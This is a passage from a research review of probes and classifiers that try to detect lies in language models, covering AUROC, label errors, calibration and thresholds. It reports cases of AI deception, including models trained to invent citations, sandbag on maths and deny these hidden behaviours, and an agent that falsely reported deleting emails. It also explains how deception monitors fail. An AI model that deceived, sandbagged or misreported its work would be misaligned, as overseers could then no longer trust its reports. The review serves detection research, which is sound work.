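| Llama-70B | Base | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Llama-70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The probe's lead is smaller after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons, though results on the other two datasets are mixed. For the largest model, Llama-405B, the logistic probe's lead was 0.06 on TruthfulQA and at most 0.02 elsewhere. Size and tuning don't guarantee a small lead, since Qwen3-27B had leads of 0.31 to 0.42 on the four datasets where the team tested it. The team obtained every output without the chat format that tuned models normally receive, so some of these leads may reflect poor prompting.

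### Training every reader on the same labels

For lie detection, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* comes closest to a matched comparison. The team trained classifiers on transcripts in which a user asks one of four language models whether a statement is true. All the classifiers were trained on the same labels and differed only in their inputs. The most limited ones used only the words of the question and reply. Others also used eight numbers summarising the reply's output probabilities, such as the average log-probability of its tokens. The rest added hidden states averaged over the reply, starting with the layer nearest the output.

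The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for different numbers of labelled transcripts.

| What the classifier sees | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

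A classifier trained on one hidden layer with 100 labels did better on average than one trained on text and log-probabilities with 3,000 labels. Deeper layers added little, and the largest classifiers did only slightly better than the smallest. On Mistral, however, the classifier without hidden layers scored higher, reaching 0.883 with 3,000 labels compared with 0.849 for one hidden layer with 100. On Gemma the two were almost equal, at 0.932 and 0.930. More labels can therefore sometimes substitute for access to the activations, but they didn't on Llama and Qwen.

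Since every classifier had the same labels, the labels alone can't explain the hidden layer's advantage. But it's hard to conclude that the information was missing from the text, because the text classifiers saw only the length of the question and reply and their word counts, compressed into 128 numbers for each. They also lacked knowledge that a reader could use. In one transcript, a model instructed to deceive replied that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The dataset includes only statements that the model answers correctly in neutral conditions, so a reader who knows that Bishkek is a city could label this reply a lie from its text. A classifier trained on word counts from 3,000 examples lacks that knowledge. A classifier trained on the hidden layer can use what the language model has learned about the world, but another language model could supply the same kind of knowledge by reading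 the reply.

The comparison also favored the hidden states. The instruction to deceive was in a system prompt, a message that precedes the conversation. The team included this prompt when computing the hidden states but left it out of the text classifiers' input. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting the instruction.

Results on other kinds of lies suggest that much of what the classifiers had learned was specific to their training data. With all layers and 3,000 labels, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on three new kinds. On one new kind, wrong multiple-choice answers to users who had stated a harmful purpose, the AUROC was highest with text and log-probabilities, and adding hidden states lowered it. Training on more labels of the original kind also made the hidden-state classifiers slightly worse on the new lies, on average.

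### How much of the lead survives

Across these studies, the probe's lead in discrimination is smallest when the model has learned to do the task through its output. The lead disappears for T0 and the specialised forecaster, and nearly disappears for the largest Llama models on most datasets. It is larger for base models and for general-purpose models that have had little practice in stating their confidence. A simple explanation is that both kinds of model often contain the information, and training connects it to the output. The comparisons can't confirm this, because further training may also improve the model's internal representations.

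A probe's lead also shrinks when it is compared with a stronger baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares its probes with a trained classifier that uses only features of the text. The probe had an AUROC of 0.814 against the classifier's 0.778 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.809 against 0.773 for one with 8 billion. The lead of about 0.035 is well beyond chance in both cases, but it would have appeared to be more than 0.3 if the probe had been compared only with guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

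Kirin found a similar reduction on the second set of logic puzzles. Adding hidden states to the token log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153, but by only about 0.05 once the baseline also included simple features of the question. Most of the apparently unexpressed information was therefore available from the question itself.

Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe did better when they compared answers to the same question, so features of the question can't explain its advantage. That comparison isn't fully matched either, because only the probe learned from labels.

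A probe can be more useful in practice even when its lead in AUROC is small or absent. On Qwen2.5's answers to GSM8K problems, Gulati and Wunder found no clear difference in AUROC between the probe and the probability of YES. But when they selected the 5% of answers with the lowest scores for review, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. It caught more errors at this 5% level in all six of their tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 points. AUROC averages over every share of answers that could be reviewed, and most of those shares are irrelevant to someone who can check only 5%. So a tie in AUROC doesn't rule out step 2 for the part of the ranking that a particular user needs.

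Even if a probe outperforms a well-trained text classifier, it may not be using information specific to the model that gave the answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by comparing a probe on that model's activations with probes on other models' activations. If a probe on another model predicts the errors equally well, the original probe is detecting features of the question or knowledge that models share, rather than information to which the answering model has privileged access.

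The probe may also be detecting a judgment that the model would give if asked. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which the model misjudged whether a response was correct. When the misjudgments were confident, directions fitted to correctness labels often scored wrong responses that the model endorsed above right ones that it rejected. Such a probe can outperform the token probabilities of the original answer, but a researcher could get much of the same information by asking the model whether its answer was right.

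## From better discrimination to lying: what the labels measure

If a probe has a higher AUROC than the recalibrated output, and neither the text nor the question explains its lead, then step 3 holds, because the activations contain information about truth that the output doesn't express. Step 4 is the further claim that the model knows the truth and withholds it. AUROC, DSC and the Brier score compare a reader's scores with a label. In most of the studies so far, the label recorded whether a statement was true or an answer correct, not whether the model believed what it wrote.

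### One false answer under four labels

A user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it replies "Sydney". The capital is Canberra. The four labels in common use can differ for this reply, depending on why the model gave it.

| Why the model replied "Sydney" | Statement is false | Answer is wrong | Model believes otherwise | Model intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It consistently treats Sydney as the capital | Yes | Yes | No | No |
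| The user asked for an example of a wrong answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| It is playing a character who is bad at geography | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| It knows the capital and wants the user to lose a quiz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the reply is what the user asked for, although a grader that only looks for "Canberra" would mark it wrong.

Deception doesn't require a falsehood either. A sales chatbot that is asked whether a phone is waterproof might reply that many customers take theirs to the pool, which could be true and still mislead. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such statements.

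The choice of label can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a model gives 200 replies, of which 100 are true, 80 are sincere mistakes and 20 are lies. One detector flags every false reply, and the other flags only the lies.

| Detector | AUROC for falsehoods | AUROC for lies |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every falsehood | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Flags only lies | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The falsehood detector flags every falsehood and nothing else, but 80 of the 100 replies it flags are not lies. Its DSC is 0.25 out of a possible 0.25 for falsehoods, and 0.01 out of a possible 0.09 for lies. The "deception" corner in the 2023 plot by Liu and colleagues has the same weakness. Its label was the correct answer, so a confident mistake could also appear there.

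Intent is the hardest label to assign. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. It contrasts this with simpler deception in animals, such as a stick insect whose body shape misleads predators or an opossum that plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, because it may have learned a reflex without aiming to make Alice believe something. To tell a reflex from strategic deception, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

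### Features that go along with truth

Even when the label is simply whether a statement is true, a probe may succeed by detecting something else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for the larger model LLaMA-30B. On topics left out of training, accuracy was again good, at 81–83% for scientific facts and 72–77% for statements about companies. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy dropped to 37–41% on the facts and 43–56% on the companies.

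About half the negated statements were true, so a misplaced cut-off alone can't explain accuracy that far below 50%. The classifiers for scientific facts must have scored many false negated statements above true ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements on the other topic. Accuracy rose only to 53–60% on the facts and 57–63% on the companies. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

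They compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand in the background. More varied training data can rule out some such features, but researchers can only use statements whose truth they can label without dispute. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and most contested claims. Among the remaining statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "found in textbooks". If a few labels are wrong because the labellers share a popular misconception, a probe that detects common belief will score better than one that detects truth.

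Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested three rival explanations by building datasets in which truth and the suspected feature point in opposite directions:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards false answers and several examples that follow it, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express that belief.
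- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, and a wrong answer has the requested format.

The table shows the AUROC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones with Llama 3.3 70B. In the last column, both answers come after a prompt that assigns an "anti-factual" persona, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician.

| Probe's training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Anti-factual persona |
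|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| New probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Likelihood is a poor explanation for the first and third probes, which pass that test easily. Compliance is a serious problem for all four older probes, which tended to give the higher truth score to the answer that was wrong but correctly formatted.

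The new probe is a linear classifier trained on simple facts, including cases where the prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues chose the training data to remove those features. The persona result is more impressive, but that test isn't independent of the training design either, because the true answer is again the less likely and less compliant one. Other such features probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but had an AUROC of only 0.17 with the anti-factual personas.

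### Probes trained without labels

A method that uses no truth labels can't inherit labellers' mistakes, which was part of the appeal of Contrast-Consistent Search. But it still has to pick out truth from everything else that the activations represent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* shows why its objective can't do this. For each question, the search wants the probabilities for the "Yes" version, p₊, and the "No" version, p₋, to minimise

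(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

A probe can get the best possible score while ignoring truth by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it contains the letter k. The probe sets p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 when the feature is present, and does the reverse when it is absent. Both terms are then zero for every question.

The proof doesn't show that the search will find such a feature in practice, so the team tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The search's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

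In a third experiment, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. The worked examples in the prompt explained this habit, but Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. Nearly half of the probes gave the wrong answers she would have given about companies and were right on most other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

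The results undermine the inference from logical consistency to knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with an identity. The probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, is always one. A search for probabilities that add up to one could therefore find that property instead of truth. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the results don't mean that the sentiment was missing from the activations. They also don't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs, since the probe in the second experiment might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

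They also ran the search with LLaMA-30B on plain statements and their negations. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mainly learned to recognise which sentence contained the negation.

### The case for representations of truth

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute the lesson that Levinstein and Herrmann drew from negation. They trained four kinds of simple probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. For the stronger models, the choice of probe made almost no difference. They conclude that the probes failed because the weaker models did not represent truth consistently, and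 that simple probes are good enough to find a consistent representation where one exists. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because random guessing scores 0.5.

They also ran a control to check whether a probe creates the pattern it finds. On Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the four probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for statements about animals. With the trained weights, all four reached 1, so the patterns the probes used came from the model's training.

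There is also a theoretical reason to expect such representations. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt the probes, but they reject some critics' argument that a system trained only to predict the next word can't be sensitive to truth. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. They think whether models do this is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that language models represent the world, and they reply to objections, including the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything the models do.

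This and the new probe's success on the persona test make it plausible that capable models represent something close to truth. But representing truth is not enough for belief. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use that information in its task, and the representation must be capable of being wrong.

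Probe accuracy bears only on the first condition. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster who uses her uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so she reverses each tip and does well. All the information in her forecasts comes from him, but the forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he keeps trading on what he believes. A probe's probabilities can likewise be perfectly calibrated without being the model's degrees of belief, because training rewards the probe, not the model, for getting those probabilities right.

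The third condition matters for scoring because a probe that reads a model's beliefs should be wrong about the truth whenever the model is sincerely wrong. These errors lower the probe's AUROC for truth, even though it has read the beliefs correctly.

### How Liars' Bench labels a lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors directly on lies. They count a model as lying if it states something it believes is false. Since no one can observe a model's beliefs directly, they infer them from its behavior in other contexts. In one part of the benchmark, a model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous science. A wrong answer to a prompt that mentions a harmful purpose counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under several harmless phrasings. Other parts use models trained to behave as if the user had a particular gender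 and to deny knowing the user's gender.

This rule excludes most false statements made out of simple ignorance, which is a large improvement over labelling every falsehood a lie. But it assumes that the model's belief carries over from one prompt to the next. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the model to hold the contrary belief in the context where it makes the false statement.

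Smith and colleagues give examples where the belief may not carry over. When they told Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was honest. Prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, had a weaker effect, since Gemini nearly always identified itself correctly once it was told it could stop role-playing.

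Role-play also makes lies hard to label. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini denied the breach, but it also described snapping to attention and fixing its eyes on the president, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues still count a persona's falsehoods as lies if they contradict what the default assistant says, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. That is a sensible choice for a safety tool, but doing well on such labels doesn't show that a detector can detect an intention to mislead.

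A model may also be following an instruction. In an earlier version of the benchmark's dangerous-science questions, the model had to answer the user with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. It didn't try to hide the error, so the reply looks more like an awkward refusal than a deception. Kretschmar and colleagues have since toned those prompts down.

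### What wrong labels do to the scores

Some labels are simply mistaken. Take 50 lies and 50 honest replies, and a perfect detector that gives every lie a score of 1 and every honest reply a score of 0. Now flip 10% of the labels at random, five in each group. The 50 replies labelled "lie" consist of 45 lies and 5 honest replies, and the 50 labelled "honest" consist of 45 honest replies and 5 lies. They form 2,500 pairs:

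| Reply labelled "lie" | Reply labelled "honest" | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Honest | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Lie | Lie | 225 | 112.5 |
| Honest | Honest | 225 | 112.5 |
| Honest | Lie | 25 | 0 |

The detector's measured AUROC is 2,250 / 2,500 = 0.90, and its accuracy is 90%. DSC suffers more and drops from 0.25 to 0.16. The detector also now appears slightly overconfident, with an MCB of 0.01, because only 90% of the replies it is certain about have the label "lie". If half the replies are lies and a share e of the labels is flipped at random, then

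measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(true AUROC − 0.5).

With 10% flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and a probe's lead of 0.10 over the output shrinks to 0.08.

Real error rates may be higher. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key for the benchmark's dangerous-science questions, and it flagged about 30% of the questions as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer. Manual spot checks found a comparable rate. In the transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, the checker disagreed with the key for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If all of these replies had the wrong label, a perfect detector would score only 0.765. That assumption is pessimistic, since the checker also makes mistakes, and on a question with four options a wrong key doesn't always reverse the label. Still, label errors may account for much of a mediocre score on this part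 of the benchmark.

Random labelling errors pull all detectors towards 0.5 but leave their ranking unchanged on average. Systematic errors can change the ranking. In the 200-reply example, labelling all 80 sincere mistakes as lies makes the falsehood detector look perfect and reduces the real lie detector to 0.60.

### Proving a hidden belief

Better labels would require better evidence of what a model believes at the moment it lies. Asking an honest model usually reveals what it believes, if its answers stay consistent when the questions are rephrased. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning may fail with a model that is keeping up a lie, and that researchers then have to rely on its behaviour in other contexts, where its belief may be different.

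To test a detector of hidden beliefs, researchers need examples of hidden beliefs that they have confirmed by some other method. As Cooney and colleagues note, this limits tests to lies that some method can already expose. A detector may succeed much more often on these lies than on lies that no existing method can find.

Confessions are also unreliable as labels, because a model can confess to hidden behaviours it was never trained to have. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four such behaviours, including inventing citations. It confessed to them in 17.5–20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

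A model's written reasoning is better evidence when it states a plan to deceive. But labeling answers by this reasoning marks deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it, so a test that uses these labels can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of reasoning about deception. Researchers can instead train a chosen belief into a model, but they must then check whether the model acquired it. For the test models they built, Cooney and colleagues combine training with checks of the written reasoning.

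Actions can help break the circle. People often infer beliefs from actions, for example that an investor who keeps buying a company's shares expects it to do well. A model that denies knowing a user's gender but consistently chooses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French gives similar evidence. Such evidence can still be ambiguous. Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier model trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. Smith and colleagues expect clearer cases from models that act as agents, because their actions can contradict their claims.

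### A model that is sincerely wrong

The model that has always treated Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong but isn't lying, so a lie detector should not flag its answer. A reply that isn't flagged can therefore still be false or harmful. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes for inner conflict will miss harmful models that believe what they say.

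Some lie datasets leave this case out. Von Klinski and colleagues keep only questions that the model gets right under a neutral prompt, and Cooney and colleagues do the same in their tests of prompted lies. This is a reasonable way to ensure that a false reply contradicts something the model knows. But in the prompted tests, nearly every false reply is then labelled a lie and every true one honest, so a good fact-checker could get a perfect score.

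Adding questions that the model reliably gets wrong would separate the two kinds of detector:

| What the model believes | What it replies | Falsehood detector | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Silent | Silent |
| Canberra | Sydney | Flags | Flags |
| Sydney | Sydney | Flags | Silent |
| Sydney | Canberra | Silent | Flags |

The two detectors give the same verdicts in the first two rows and opposite verdicts in the last two. The last row is a lie only under the definition in Liars' Bench, because Cooney and colleagues also require the statement to be false. Researchers could produce cases like the last row by telling a model to lie about yes-or-no questions that it consistently gets wrong, so that its attempted lies are true.

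## When thresholds move to new data, and why calibration still matters

Suppose a researcher has correct labels for lies and a detector that ranks most lies above honest replies. She still needs a cut-off before the detector can flag anything, and many studies leave that for later. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict false positive limits to future work, since its aim is to study how models represent lies. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, state the view more generally. They hold that ranking is what matters in monitoring, and credit the point to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). Spelled out, the argument for ignoring calibration runs like this:

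1. A correction that preserves order can repair a detector's probabilities and cut-off.
2. No such correction can repair its ranking.
3. Fitting the correction takes few labels, and the people who deploy the detector will have them.
4. Once fitted, the correction stays right.
5. So researchers should compare detectors by their ranking alone.

The first two premises are true as long as the detector's probabilities are in the right order. The problems are the labels and the assumption that scores don't shift on new data. Bajwa and Poesio themselves note that thresholds are not comparable between the training data and new data. That is a sensible reason to report AUROC in a research paper, but a deployed detector still needs a threshold for new data.

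For example, suppose the scores of honest replies form a bell curve, and the scores of lies form an equally wide one centred two standard deviations higher. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies catches 37% of lies. Now suppose that on new data every score is one standard deviation lower. The AUROC is still 0.92, but the same threshold catches only 9% of lies. If every score is one standard deviation higher instead, the threshold catches 75% of lies and flags 9% of honest replies.

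### Whether the labels exist

Weather forecasters find out each day whether it rained, but researchers have no such labels for the lies that matter most. Cooney and colleagues point out that there are no known examples of highly capable models lying strategically about their goals, so researchers have to use stand-ins. Truth probes have a similar problem with questions that people cannot check. A researcher can fit a correction to easy statements that she can label, but she then has to assume that it also works on the hard ones.

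When labels from the new data are available, they can improve discrimination as well as calibration. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on three kinds of deception that were not in their training data, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 for insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled examples from each target, using a reduced version of the same activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively. The activations contained the information needed to detect each kind of deception, but the original probes had learned the wrong direction in activation space.

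This weakens the contrast between easily corrected calibration and fixed discrimination. A researcher needs labels from the new setting to be sure of either, and with enough of them she can often improve both. Without labels, she may not even know whether high scores still indicate lies. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, found that each of the five linear probes it tested tended to score honest responses above lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

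### Setting a threshold without labelled lies

A researcher without labels can still use a known base rate to set the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues could centre theirs on the median because exactly half of their conclusions were valid. With a truth probe, a researcher can create the same even split without knowing the answers by scoring each statement together with its negation. One of the two is true, so she picks the one with the higher score. Comparing the scores cancels any offset they share, as it did on SciQ. This assumes that the probe treats negated sentences like plain ones, which many probes don't.

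There is no equivalent method for lies, because researchers are usually trying to find out what share of the replies are lies. If 20 of 1,000 replies are lies and the detector ranks them perfectly, a cut-off at the median catches all 20 but also flags 480 honest replies.

A more common method sets the threshold on honest replies alone, for instance to flag 1% of them. Honest replies are much easier to collect than lies, but a strict threshold needs a lot of them. If the researcher sets the threshold at the third-highest of 200 honest scores, two replies score above it, and the true false positive rate could easily be from 0.3% to 3.6%. With 2,000 replies and 20 above the threshold, the range narrows to about 0.7–1.5%. The method also assumes that honest replies in deployment score like the collected ones, and it doesn't measure how many lies the detector will catch.

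She could instead flag the highest-scoring 1% of each day's replies, with no fixed threshold. This fixes the number of cases to review, but on a day without lies every flag is a false alarm.

If the detector's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) carry over from earlier tests, the share of flagged replies reveals the share of lies:

share of lies = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 8% of replies, the implied lie rate is 4%. But if the FPR on the new data is 0.08, the same result is consistent with no lies. When lies are rare, a small error in the FPR can cause a large relative error in the estimated lie rate.

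Researchers can also simulate the move to new data by holding out some types of lies for testing. Anthropic collected lies from open models in 12 settings, trained those models on half of the lie types to say whether they had lied, and tested them on the rest. This kind of test shows how well a detector handles unfamiliar lies, provided that real lies differ from the known types no more than the known types differ from each other.

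### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues set thresholds on honest data and then tested them on lies from two very different sources. For the Apollo probe (their version of the deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), the Did-You-Lie probe and the unrelated-questions classifier, they chose thresholds that flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The fourth detector, a language model acting as a judge, counts a reply as a lie if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, a cutoff the team chose by judgment.

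The prompted lies are answers to trivia questions. The team wrote 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The judge did badly on older models that write no reasoning before they answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, for example, its balanced accuracy was 0.53.

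For the trained lies, the team built 13 test models with seven hidden behaviours from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some models invent citations about AI safety or promote themselves, some assume the user is a man or a woman, and some deliberately get maths questions wrong when asked in English. For each model, the team described the behaviour in a system prompt, recorded the model's replies and had another model make small edits. They then trained the original model on the edited replies without the prompt. Each test model reasons openly about its behaviour but denies it in its answer.

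The team discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, and the results are decent evidence that the models held it. Among the models with a belief about the user's gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

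The detectors then had to separate denials of the hidden behaviour from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age. The table gives medians. The last column, which is not in the paper, is an estimate of the balanced accuracy that the best cut-off would reach on the trained lies if the scores of lies and honest replies formed equally wide bell curves.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | Best cut-off, trained |
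|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Part of that accuracy comes from how the replies were selected, because the team kept replies whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads the reasoning.

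Balanced accuracy alone makes the Apollo probe look useless on trained lies, but its AUROC shows that it still ranks them above honest answers more often than chance. Its balanced accuracy fell by 0.33. About 0.17 of that is lost discrimination, since even the best cut-off would give only 0.68, down from 0.85. The other 0.16 is due to a poorly placed cut-off. Lost discrimination accounts for about 0.26 of the 0.35 drop for the unrelated-questions classifier, and about 0.13 of the 0.16 drop for the Did-You-Lie probe.

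These estimates assume that the scores follow bell curves, but the AUROC also sets a limit that holds for any shape. If the TPR exceeds the FPR by at most J at every cut-off, the area under the ROC curve is at most 1 − (1 − J)² / 2. An AUROC of 0.75 requires a J of at least 0.29, which means the best cut-off must have a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + 0.29) / 2, or about 0.65. So at least 0.13 of the Apollo probe's drop comes from where the cut-off was placed.

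The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 doesn't necessarily mean that its scores had drifted, because the strict limit of 1% false positives could also explain it. With the same bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that flags exactly 1% of honest replies catches only about 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, which is close to the probe's. The threshold may have kept false positives near 1% as intended, with a ranking too weak to catch many lies at that rate. The share of honest control answers that the probe flagged would help show which explanation is right. A looser threshold would raise balanced accuracy in either case, but if the scores had not drifted, it would do so by breaking the 1% limit.

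A further experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of the behaviour. The team gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts about the user's gender, without any training. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, and the unrelated-questions classifier did about as badly. Both evidently fail on this kind of lie whether or not training produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so training does seem to make these lies harder for that probe to detect.

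### A correction that cut detection from 96% to 73%

Thresholds can also go wrong without any change in the data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code.

The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be set so that 1% of honest replies have averages above it. The code instead pooled all the token scores and used the value that 1% of them exceeded. After the correction, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

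When the code pools tokens, long replies count for more than short ones, but all replies count equally when each is reduced to one average. The averages of short replies also vary more. Either could explain why the correct threshold is higher, though Cooney and colleagues don't test this.

The correction changes no scores, so the probe ranks the role-playing replies exactly as before. Bajwa and Poesio quote an AUROC of 0.964 for the original probe on this dataset, which the mistake would not have affected. Comparing detectors by AUROC would have avoided the error, but it wouldn't have shown how many lies the probe catches at the advertised false positive rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as the layer, could change the detection rate greatly.

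### A high AUROC with few detections

A detector can also catch few lies even when its threshold is set correctly. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put them under pressure with problems such as a broken file or a notice from someone in authority. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, an agent ran out of search queries, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

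The team replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probes therefore can't show what the original agent believed, but they might still catch misleading reports. The table gives results for transcripts from Gemini models. False positive rates are per neutral turn, and detection rates are per transcript.

| Target | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
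|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Despite a high AUROC of 0.979, the probe misses four out of five false claims at a 1% false positive rate. Miscalibration can't explain this, because the team chose each threshold to produce the stated false positive rate.

The shape of the ROC curve explains this. False positive rates below 2% take up only a fiftieth of the plot's width, so a detector can fail completely there and lose almost no area under the curve. A detector that caught no lies up to a 2% false positive rate and every lie above it would have an AUROC of 0.98. If the scores for lies and honest turns formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to detection rates of about 71%, 79% and 89% at the three thresholds. The real probe does much worse at the strictest threshold and better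 at the loosest, which suggests that a few honest turns score higher than most of the false claims.

The test set has only 37 transcripts with false claims, so 18.9% is seven transcripts, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 34%. The three points also may not lie exactly on the ROC curve, because one rate counts turns and the other counts transcripts. But Zhang and colleagues are right that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee many detections when false alarms must be rare.

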